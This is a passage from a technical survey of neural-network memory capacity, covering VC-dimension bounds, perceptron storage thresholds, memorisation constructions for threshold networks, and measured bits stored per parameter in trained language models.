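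Multiplexing also provides an even larger explicit set of points. Of the 100 inputs, 14 form the selector and 86 carry data. The set pairs each of the 9,901 selector patterns with 87 data strings, namely the all-zero string and the 86 strings with a single 1. Each hidden neuron can fit any labels on the 87 strings paired with its own pattern, so the network can fit any labels on all 861,387 points.

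### The extra logarithm

For a network with N neurons and P parameters, Baum and Haussler proved that the VC dimension is at most

2P·log2(e·N).

This follows from their bound of (N·e·m/P)^P on the number of ways the network can label m inputs. Each additional point doubles the number of possible labellings, but the bound grows only like m^P. When m reaches 2P·log2(e·N), the bound is below 2^m, so the network cannot produce every labelling. For A(100, 9901, 1), this limit is about 30 million points. The argument also holds for real-valued inputs.

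Maass proved in 1994 that the logarithm is necessary. Many researchers had suspected otherwise, because a single neuron's VC dimension equals its number of parameters, and it was hard to imagine a network's VC dimension exceeding the sum of its neurons' VC dimensions.

His network uses the storage method described earlier, for a table with M rows, M columns and log2 M bits in each entry. Each input in his set has three blocks, each containing a single 1. The blocks select a row, a column and one bit of the entry there, and that bit is the input's label. The network can store any such table, so it can produce every labelling of these M²·log2 M inputs with at most 17M² connections.

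From this Maass derived that the VC dimension is of order W·log W for a large class of fully connected layered networks. The class contains every such network with n inputs, order n neurons in total and at least two hidden layers, if the first hidden layer has order n neurons and the second has at least 4·log2 n. Baum and Haussler's bound is therefore tight up to a constant factor for these networks. In A(n, n, n, 1), C/n is of order n² and V is of order n²·log n, so C/n can be smaller than V by a logarithmic factor.

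In Maass's construction, the logarithmic factor makes the number of points exceed the number of connections only once M reaches 2^17, at about 275 billion connections.

Baum and Haussler used these bounds to prove that order (P/ε)·log(N/ε) training examples are enough for an error rate of at most ε on new examples, if the network misclassifies at most a fraction ε/2 of the training examples. They also showed that, for some distributions, any learning algorithm needs order V/ε examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these results suggest about ten examples per weight for 90% accuracy, which agrees with Bernard Widrow's rule of thumb. The earlier guarantee, based on counting functions, could require order n1·W examples. Using the VC dimension replaces the factor n1 with a logarithm, but the number of examples still exceeds the number of weights.

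### Two random points per weight

Fitting every labelling of a set is much harder than fitting a typical one. Suppose that K points are in general position and that a coin toss decides each label. For a neuron with n weights and no bias, the region count divided by 2^K gives the probability that some choice of weights fits all the labels:

[binom(K−1, 0) + binom(K−1, 1) + ... + binom(K−1, n−1)] / 2^(K−1).

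This is also the probability that K−1 coin tosses give at most n−1 heads, and it equals exactly one half when K = 2n. For this reason Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the neuron a natural capacity of two random patterns per weight. The transition becomes sharper as n grows:

| Weights n | K = 1.8n | K = 2n | K = 2.2n |
|---|---|---|---|
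| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 99.9999% | 50% | 0.001% |

If the points arrive one at a time, the number the neuron can fit before it first fails has the same distribution as the number of coin tosses needed to get n heads, so its average is exactly 2n.

Cover also asked when the examples determine the label of a new point. Suppose all the labellings a neuron can produce are equally likely, and there are β examples per weight. For large n, the probability that both labels remain possible for the new point is close to 1 when β is below 2, and close to 1/(β − 1) when β is above 2. With ten examples per weight, the label is still ambiguous for about one new point in nine.

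In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner approached storage from the side of the weights. She asked what fraction of all weight vectors of a fixed length store α·n random patterns. She also allowed for a margin κ, which requires each weighted sum to be on the correct side of the threshold by at least κ standard deviations. A margin helps a network to recover a stored pattern from a damaged version. Gardner found that the largest possible number of patterns per weight is

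α(κ) = 1 / [(1 + κ²)·Φ(κ) + κ·φ(κ)],

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution. The formula gives 2 patterns per weight with no margin, 0.96 with a margin of 0.5 and 0.52 with a margin of 1.

Gardner derived the result with the replica trick, a non-rigorous method in which physicists calculate averages for a whole number of copies of a system and then extend the formula to zero copies. Shcherbina and Tirozzi later proved the result for every margin κ ≥ 0 in *Rigorous Solution of the Gardner Problem*. Their patterns are random strings of −1s and 1s, so the threshold of two patterns per weight also holds for random corners of the cube, which are not always in general position. Each pattern restricts the weights to a half-space, and the proof relies on the intersection of these half-spaces being convex.

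### Weights of −1 and 1

The set of allowed weights is not convex if every weight must be −1 or 1. A neuron with n such weights has 2^n settings, and each random pattern rules out half of them on average. Storing K patterns therefore leaves an average of 2^(n−K) settings, so one pattern per weight is an upper limit. The true limit is lower because rare sets of patterns with exceptionally many solutions raise this average.

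In 1989 Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard used the replica method to predict a threshold of about 0.833 patterns per weight. Proving it took 37 years:

- In the late 1990s, Jeong Han Kim and James Roche, and separately Michel Talagrand, proved only that the threshold is above 0 and below 1 by some fixed amount.
- Ding and Sun (2018), in *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron*, proved that the predicted value is a lower bound, on the condition that a certain function of one variable has its maximum at zero.
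- *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024) gave a complete proof of an upper bound of 0.847, using Shcherbina and Tirozzi's theorem.
- Huang (2024), in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron*, proved the matching upper bound, on a similar condition for a function of two variables.
- *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) verified both conditions with computer arithmetic that keeps rigorous track of rounding errors.

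The threshold has therefore now been proved to exist, and its value is between 0.833078599 and 0.833078600 for both Gaussian patterns and random patterns of −1s and 1s. A neuron with 1,000 weights, each −1 or 1, can store about 833 random patterns, compared with about 2,000 if the weights can be any real numbers.

Weights that store the patterns may still be hard to find. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved a prediction from physics that almost every solution is isolated, meaning that every other solution differs from it in at least a fixed fraction of the weights. This happens because, for a typical solution, about √n patterns have weighted sums very close to the threshold. Changing one weight shifts every sum slightly, which gives each of these patterns a fixed chance of ending up on the wrong side. A neighbouring setting therefore stores all the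 patterns with probability only about e^(−c·√n), where c is a positive constant. Physicists also predict dense regions of many solutions, but Gong and Li's argument implies that only an exponentially small fraction of solutions have exponentially many others nearby.

### Random points and a few hidden neurons

Region counting does not give an exact threshold for networks with a hidden layer. Graeme Mitchison and Richard Durbin pointed out in 1989 that the number of labellings a multilayer network can produce varies between sets of points, even when all the sets are in general position. Upper and lower bounds are still possible, and those below combine results from earlier sections.

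In A(n, 2, 1) with real weights, one input can act as a selector that divides K random corners of the cube into two groups of about K/2. Multiplexing assigns one hidden neuron to each group, and each neuron can fit about 2n random labels. The network can therefore fit about 4n labelled corners, or about two for each of its roughly 2n weights.

Multiplying the region bounds for the two hidden neurons by the 14 functions that the output neuron can compute gives an upper bound on the number of ways the network can label K points. If K is larger than about 9.1n, this bound is exponentially smaller than 2^K, so the network almost certainly cannot fit random labels. The threshold for two hidden neurons therefore lies between 2 and about 4.5 patterns per weight. For four hidden neurons, the same arguments give a range from 2 to about 6.

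A network can also fit every labelling with a number of connections proportional to K if the K corners are random. Baum and Haussler divide the corners at random into groups. For any labelling, each group has a hyperplane that passes through its corners with label 1 and misses all the other corners. Two hidden neurons with parallel hyperplanes, one slightly to each side, isolate these corners in a thin slice. The output neuron outputs 1 if the input lies in any slice.

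This works if the corners in a group, as vectors of −1s and 1s, are linearly independent and their span contains no other corners except their negatives. Baum and Haussler relied on Odlyzko's theorem about random sign vectors, which limited the groups to n − 10n/ln n corners. That number is positive only when the network has more than 22,026 inputs. The theorem Xie proved in 2026 allows groups of n − 1. A hidden layer of 2K/(n − 1) neurons, rounded up to the next even number, is therefore almost always enough if K grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

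### Points in general position

Theorems about random points do not cover unusual datasets, so memory capacity requires a guarantee for every set of points that meets some condition. If the only condition is that the K points are distinct, K−1 hidden neurons in one layer are enough. The construction projects the points onto a line that keeps them distinct, and each neuron cuts the line between two neighbours.

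Eric Baum's *On the capabilities of multilayer perceptrons* (1988) improved this to K/n hidden neurons, rounded up, for K points in general position in n dimensions. The construction again uses slices. It divides the points with the rarer label, at most half of the total, into groups of n and passes a hyperplane through each group. Because the points are in general position, the hyperplane misses all the others, so two hidden neurons can isolate the group. For 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, at most 500 have the rarer label, so five groups are enough, which take ten hidden neurons and about 1,000 connections.

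Some sets of K labelled points in n dimensions need at least (K−1)/n neurons in the first hidden layer, whatever the depth of the network. One example is a set of K points on the curve (t, t², ..., tⁿ), which no hyperplane crosses more than n times, with labels that alternate along the curve. Some neuron in the first hidden layer must separate each pair of neighbouring points, because later layers cannot distinguish points that produce the same outputs from that layer. There are K−1 such pairs, and each neuron can separate at most n of them.

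Points on a straight line are even harder for threshold networks to fit. Each neuron cuts the line at most once, so K points with alternating labels require K−1 neurons in the first hidden layer. A ReLU network doesn't need this many because a single neuron can output a point's position along the line.

Baum also used Cover's count to show that any network able to fit every labelling needs at least order K/log K weights. Because √K neurons can have about K connections between them, he suggested that a network with two hidden layers might need only order √K neurons and order K weights. The points on a curve are a counterexample when n is much smaller than √K, so Baum proposed restricting the inputs to corners of the cube or to random points from a bounded region.

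### Sparse random layers

Baum's question remained open for three decades. Vershynin answered it in 2020, up to logarithmic factors, for points on the unit sphere that are not too close together. His theorem covers networks with three or more hidden layers. He calls all connections deep except those into the first two hidden layers and the output neuron. If a network has at least C·K·log⁵K deep connections, for some constant C, it can fit any labels on K suitable points.

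The first two hidden layers have random weights and high thresholds, so each input activates only a few of their neurons. Suppose each of the n neurons in a layer is on with probability 1/√n. If n is 10,000, an input activates about 100 neurons, and two unrelated inputs share only about one active neuron. Their activation patterns are therefore almost orthogonal.

Inputs that are close together tend to activate the same neurons, so Vershynin uses two random layers. The first turns separated points into roughly orthogonal patterns, and the second makes them orthogonal up to an error of about 1/√n. These layers replace the block enrichment that worked for the full cube.

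Fitting labels to such patterns is easy. Let v1, ..., vK be the patterns, scaled to length 1, and add up those with label 1, each with a random sign:

w = ± v1 ± v3 ± v4 ± ...

The vector w is a sum of K patterns, with a minus sign on each pattern labelled 0. Its product with a pattern in the sum is close to 1 or −1, and its product with any other pattern is close to 0. Overlaps with the other patterns in the sum add noise with variance of about K/n, which is small when K is much smaller than n. Two threshold neurons, one for each sign, can therefore recover all the labels.

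A layer of n neurons can feed many such pairs in the next layer, each fitting its own batch of somewhat fewer than n points. The number of points the network can fit then grows with the number of connections between the two layers, not just the number of neurons. Vershynin extends this to deeper networks by stacking, as in the proof of the capacity theorem.

The required distance between points is of order

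(log log w / log v)^(1/2),

where w and v are the widths of the widest and narrowest hidden layers. This shrinks extremely slowly. If all layers have the same width and the constant is 1, it falls only from 0.53 for a thousand neurons per layer to 0.44 for a million. Vershynin thought that the condition could probably be weakened.

The logarithmic factor is also large in practice. For a million points, log⁵K is about 500,000, so even with a constant of 1 the theorem requires half a million deep connections per point. A hidden layer of K−1 neurons would need fewer connections unless the points had about half a million dimensions or more. The theorem describes how the required size grows, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the size of a practical network.

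### Fitting points layer by layer

Rajput, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *An Exponential Improvement on the Memorization Capacity of Deep Threshold Networks*, greatly weakened the separation requirement. Their points only need a length of at most 1 and a distance of at least δ from one another. Alternatively, any two points can differ in direction by an angle of at least δ. The network has four parts:

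1. *Random hyperplanes turn the points into distinct bit strings.* A random hyperplane through the origin separates two points at an angle δ with probability δ/π. There are about K²/2 pairs, so order (log K)/δ neurons are enough to separate all of them. For a million points at angles of at least 0.1 radians, 833 neurons suffice.
2. *Random parities shorten the strings.* Each parity takes the XOR of a random selection of bits, and it differs between two given strings with probability 1/2. About 2·log2 K parities therefore keep all the strings distinct. For a million points, 39 bits are enough. Since a single threshold neuron cannot compute XOR, this part takes several sparse layers.
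3. *The next layers sort the strings into groups.* There are order √K·log K groups with at most √K strings each, and all the strings in a group share a prefix that no other group has. The network copies each string into a block of neurons reserved for its group and leaves all other blocks at 0.
4. *About √K neurons fit the labels.* Each of them handles one string from every group. Since different groups use different blocks, the neuron can choose its weights for each block separately. It detects its string if the label is 1 and stays off otherwise. The output neuron adds up the results.

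Grouping reduces the number of neurons because a single neuron detects strings in many groups at once. A layer that detected each string with label 1 separately could need K neurons. Only the first layer has real-valued weights. All later weights are integers of order at most log K, and together they take K bits up to logarithmic factors. Any method needs at least K bits, because there are 2^K labellings.

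The table compares the constructions, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Condition on K points in n dimensions | Neurons | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct | K | n·K |
| General position (Baum) | K/n | the larger of K and n |
| Unit sphere, distance at least δ (Vershynin) | e^(1/δ²) + √K | e^(1/δ²)·(n + √K) + K |
| Length at most 1, distance at least δ (Rajput and colleagues) | 1/δ + √K | n/δ + K |

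For δ = 0.1, the term e^(1/δ²) is about 10^43, while 1/δ is only 10.

Rajput and colleagues also prove that some dependence on δ is unavoidable. They place √K cluster centres at random on a sphere and √K points close to each centre. If every cluster contains both labels, at least one hyperplane from the first hidden layer must cut each cluster. In high dimensions, most points in a cluster lie very close to any hyperplane through its centre, so a hyperplane must pass very near the centre to divide the cluster effectively. Each hyperplane can do this for only about a fraction √δ of the clusters. The first hidden layer therefore needs at least order 1/√δ neurons, up to a logarithmic factor, compared with 1/δ in the construction. The bound holds when K is between n²/δ and (1/δ)^(n/2), again ignoring constants and logarithms.

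### Every set of Boolean inputs

Boolean inputs always satisfy the weaker separation condition. Divide every bit of an n-bit string by √n. The resulting vectors have length at most 1, and two different strings differ in at least one bit, so they are at least 1/√n apart. Setting δ = 1/√n in the theorem gives a network that can fit any labels on any K distinct corners of the cube with

- order (√n + √K)·log²K neurons, and
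- order n^1.5·log K + K·log²K weights.

For K of at least n^1.5, this is √K neurons and K weights, up to logarithmic factors. It answers Baum's question for corners of the cube, although with more than two hidden layers. Vershynin's theorem covers every set of corners only if the layers are exponentially wide, because neighbouring corners are too close together. It covers typical sets of random corners without such wide layers, since these corners are almost orthogonal when the bits are −1 and 1.

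The random first layer is unnecessary here because the inputs are already distinct bit strings. Starting with the parities reduces the first term in the number of weights from n^1.5·log K to n·log K.

The same network architecture works for every set of K corners, so its memory capacity is at least K. A suitable threshold network with W weights can therefore have a memory capacity of order W/log²W. Baum and Haussler's bound on the VC dimension limits the capacity to at most order W·log W. But Rajput and colleagues choose the architecture to suit the construction, and their theorem does not apply to every network of the same size.

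These 2021 bounds still seem to be the best known for threshold networks. More recent work such as *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) concerns ReLU networks.

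## What trained networks store, compared with the bounds

Memorisation theorems prove that suitable weights exist, but training still has to find them. Whatever weights it finds, the function the network computes can contain at most C bits of information about the training data, where C is the network's capacity. Researchers usually measure between one and four bits stored per parameter in trained networks, far less than the capacity bounds for threshold networks allow.

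### Errors that no training can avoid

The limit of C bits forces a network to make errors on complicated targets. Suppose that the shortest description of a target function on n-bit inputs takes D bits, and that a trained network gets E of the 2^n inputs wrong. Anyone who knows the architecture can then describe the target in another way. Naming the function that the network computes takes C bits, and listing the exceptions takes n bits each. This description can't be shorter than the shortest one, so C + n·E ≥ D, and

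E ≥ (D − C)/n.

Stating the number E also takes a few bits, which lowers the bound by about one error.

A network with 20 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons has a capacity of at most 420,000 bits. Almost every Boolean function of 20 bits takes nearly all 1,048,576 bits of its truth table to describe, because only about one function in 2^k can be described in k fewer bits. A function can also be described by a network and a list of the inputs it gets wrong, at 20 bits per input. For almost every target, the network therefore gets at least 628,576/20 inputs wrong, which is about 31,400, or 3% of all inputs.

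Listing this many exceptions one by one uses more bits than necessary. Specifying the set of E inputs as a whole takes log2 binom(2^20, E) bits, or about four bits per exception here. This shorter encoding raises the bound to about 153,000 errors, or 14.6% of all inputs.

More data or longer training can't remove these errors. But the bound gives no information when D is below C, and a network may still be unable to compute a function with a short description. For example, a single neuron can't compute parity, which can be defined in one line.

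### Labels and functions

Some threshold networks come close to the ceiling of n1 bits per connection. For example, A(100, 9901, 1) has at least 69 bits per connection, and its ceiling is 100.

Most of these bits concern inputs that no dataset contains. A neuron with 30 inputs has a capacity of up to about 793 bits, but on average at most 60 well-chosen examples identify its function. The labels of those examples contain only 60 bits, and the rest of the information is in the choice of inputs. In training, the dataset fixes the inputs, so the network only has to store the labels. For random labels, Cover's limit for a single neuron is two bits per weight.

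In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested whether image classifiers can learn arbitrary labels. They randomly labelled the images in CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and trained standard networks on them without changing any settings. An Inception network with 1.65 million parameters fitted every training label. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, another Inception network learned 95% of about a million random labels from 1,000 classes.

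The 50,000 training labels in CIFAR10 contain 3.3 bits each, so the smaller network stored about 0.1 bits per parameter. This is a lower limit on what it could store, because there were no more labels to fit.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models from scratch on biographies of up to 20 million fictitious people, enough data to fill the models. Each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun contain about 48 bits, and the name adds a few more. The models stored about two bits per parameter across a wide range of depths and widths when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one when it appeared 100 times. At two bits per parameter, a model with seven billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

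### 3.6 bits per parameter

A language model that completes a sentence from its training data may have memorised the sentence, or it may just be good at predicting text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses compression to distinguish the two cases. A model that gives a text x the probability p(x) can encode it in −log2 p(x) bits. The model has memorised x to the extent that this code is shorter than the best code available without the model.

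For ordinary text, the model is compared with a reference model trained on much more data. Anything the reference model predicts equally well counts as generalisation. For example, a model that correctly answers a request for 2^100 may have calculated the answer instead of memorising it.

Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each sequence contains exactly 64·11 = 704 bits, and none helps to predict another, so the models could not generalise. They had the GPT-2 architecture, with one to eight layers and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and trained for a million steps.

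As the dataset grew, the total number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues took the maximum as the model's capacity. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Their overall estimate is about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Doubling the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits increased the average amount stored from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, a gain of only 9%. All these figures are lower bounds on capacity, since gradient descent may miss weights that store more.

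Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, repeated the experiment on a pretrained model with 2.2 million parameters. The model stored 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000, which agrees well with the earlier 32-bit result. LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model, stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter. Of two adapters with about 37,000 parameters each, the one on the feedforward layers stored 3.06 bits per parameter and the one on the attention layers stored 2.03.

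The frozen model can also limit how much an adapter stores. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the network's output layer couldn't give any token a high probability. Adding one trainable number that rescaled the outputs raised this to 3.23.

Other kinds of data give lower figures. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.0 bits per parameter for an image classifier and 1.7 for a time-series model. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) found 0.785 for small transformers that learned random labels. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed language models from their factual knowledge, gives two to four bits per parameter, based on results from Allen-Zhu and Li and from Morris and colleagues.

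### Does storage grow in proportion to size?

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute the finding that the number of stored facts is proportional to the number of parameters. They attribute it to short training and limited tuning. They trained one-layer transformers on random (subject, relation, object) facts and searched for the smallest width at which a model learned every fact.

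With thorough tuning, this width grew logarithmically with the number of facts. For 49,920 facts it was 19, so the attention and feedforward layers had just 4,617 parameters. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the width grew much faster, roughly as the number of facts to the power 0.75.

But the 4,617 parameters in these layers can't contain all these facts. Each fact specifies one of 16,640 objects, which takes 14 bits, so the dataset contains about 700,000 bits. At 32 bits each, the parameters could hold fewer than 148,000 bits. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which gives every subject and object its own 19 adjustable numbers and makes up 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues include this table, they find 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets. The total is therefore still about two bits per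 parameter, although the facts are stored in a different part of the network.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how embeddings can store facts. In its construction, a subject's embedding combines the codes of all its attributes, such as birthplace and occupation, and a small feedforward network selects the requested attribute. With N subjects and R relations, a network width of order R·log N is enough, but the total number of parameters is similar to that in earlier constructions.

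Training produced similar solutions. When Ravfogel and colleagues froze the feedforward network and gave the subjects suitable new embeddings, the model could recall new facts.

In theory, transformers can memorise N facts with √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors. But *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025) points out that this requires parameters of unbounded precision.

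### Facts stored in one matrix

Most of the bounds for threshold networks concern a single output bit, but recalling a fact means choosing one answer from many. A linear associative memory is a simple model of that choice. It pairs each of n key vectors vi with its own target vector ui. For key vi, a d × d matrix M gives each target uj the score uj·(M·vi), and the memory recalls the fact if ui has the highest score.

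Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, proved that for random Gaussian vectors, the largest possible number of facts satisfies

d² = 2n·ln n

to leading order. For vectors of 1,000 dimensions, a matrix with a million weights can store about 46,500 facts.

A rough calculation explains the logarithm. When the correct score is about 1, the competing scores behave like normal random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation √n/d. The largest of n such numbers is about √(2·ln n) standard deviations above zero, so it stays below 1 only if d² is at least about 2n·ln n.

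The logarithm disappears if we count bits per weight instead of facts per weight. Each fact specifies one of n targets, which takes log2 n bits, so n facts take n·log2 n bits. Dividing by the 2n·ln n weights gives 1/(2·ln 2), or about 0.72 bits per weight.

Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, derived the same threshold from a simplified model in which each key has its own set of competing targets. They also explained why the best matrix can store the same facts with only about a quarter as many weights as the classical Hebbian rule, which adds up the products of matching targets and keys. Under the Hebbian rule, the correct scores vary widely, so some of them fall below a competing score. With the best matrix, almost every correct score is just above the largest competing score.

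Two linear layers with a hidden layer of width d/4 have half as many weights as the full matrix, but can store about 62% as many facts.

The threshold is accurate only for very large n. In simulations, Giorlandino and colleagues stored more facts than the threshold predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a further term, −3n·ln ln n, which would raise the estimate for 1,000 dimensions from 46,500 facts to about 67,000.

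A memory can store more facts if the correct target only has to rank near the top. Suppose the correct score only has to exceed the average of the top 10% of competing scores. Barnfield and colleagues show that the number of facts the memory can store is then proportional to d², with a factor given by Gardner's formula for a neuron with a margin. The margin here is about 1.75, the average of the top tenth of a standard normal distribution. The formula gives about 0.25·d² facts, or 250,000 for 1,000 dimensions, with errors on a vanishing fraction of them.

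These results assume fixed random embeddings, so the layer has to link vectors it can't change. The transformers that Ravfogel and colleagues trained could also store facts by adjusting the embeddings.

### Why the figures differ

| What the network stores | Network | Bits per weight or parameter |
|---|---|---|
| A function on the whole cube | A(100, 9901, 1) | 69 to 100 |
| Random labels, theoretical limit | One threshold neuron | 2 |
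| Random pairs, theoretical limit | Linear associative memory | 0.72 |
| Random labels, measured | Small transformers (Song and Ye) | 0.785 |
| Biographies, measured | Language models (Allen-Zhu and Li) | about 2 |
| Random facts, measured | One-layer transformers (Basareh and colleagues) | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Random tokens, measured | GPT-2 models (Morris and colleagues) | 3.51 to 3.83 |

The figure for A(100, 9901, 1) is much higher because it covers the network's behaviour on all 2^100 inputs, whereas the other rows cover only the information stored about the training data.

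The theoretical figures also assume the best possible weights, while the measurements depend on training. Basareh and colleagues found that in transformers with a fixed width of eight, the number of facts stored grew more slowly than the number of layers. In the capacity formula for threshold networks with layers of equal width, each extra layer adds the same amount. But the deeper transformers used most of their allotted training steps, so longer training might reduce the difference.

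How much a network stores also depends on its training data and method. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven eighths of the training text was junk, models stored 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 exposures per fact. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced this loss to a factor of two. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised training and with reinforcement learning. At equal accuracy, the adapter stored about three times as much information about individual examples with supervised training.

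Numerical precision limits real networks to far fewer than n1 bits per connection, and Morris and colleagues' models used about 22% of the 16 bits in each parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li's models lost no knowledge when their trained parameters were rounded to eight bits, but rounding to four bits left 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter.

The ceiling of n1 bits per connection doesn't even apply to all networks with continuous outputs, since sufficiently deep ReLU networks can exceed it.

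### Why capacity doesn't explain generalisation

Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network on CIFAR10 with either the true labels or random ones. It fitted the training set perfectly in both cases, but it classified about 86% of new images correctly after training on the true labels and about 10%, no better than guessing, after training on random labels. The network's architecture and capacity were the same, so capacity alone can't explain why it generalised only with the true labels.

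In classical learning theory, the more limited the class of functions available to a learner, the more closely its errors on the training data must match its errors on new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that the function classes of modern networks are too large for this guarantee to be useful. In newer explanations, training tends to select simple functions from those that fit the data. But no comparable theorem shows that a simple function will generalise, so these explanations also depend on the assumption that simple functions suit the task.

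There is evidence that networks have such a preference. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews work in which networks with random weights compute simple Boolean functions far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. Capacity doesn't measure this preference, because it counts each function once, however many weight settings produce it.

Experiments give some support to Baldi and Vershynin's view that being able to compute fewer functions helps deep networks generalise. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, loss on new text rose as the amount of data approached the models' capacity, then fell once the data exceeded it. One explanation is that a model that can't store every example has to find patterns that many examples share.

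A network can generalise before it has filled its capacity with memorised examples. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division modulo a prime number. Some of these models had enough estimated capacity to memorise every training example, yet generalised without memorising them first. Larger models memorised the examples first and generalised later.

Song and Ye explain the difference by comparing how long memorisation and generalisation take. In their experiments, memorising random labels took about 12·e^(11.1·f) epochs (passes through the data), where f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels fill. This is about 37 epochs when f is 0.1 and 3,100 when f is 0.5. A smaller capacity can therefore help a network generalise by slowing memorisation, even when the network has room for all the data.
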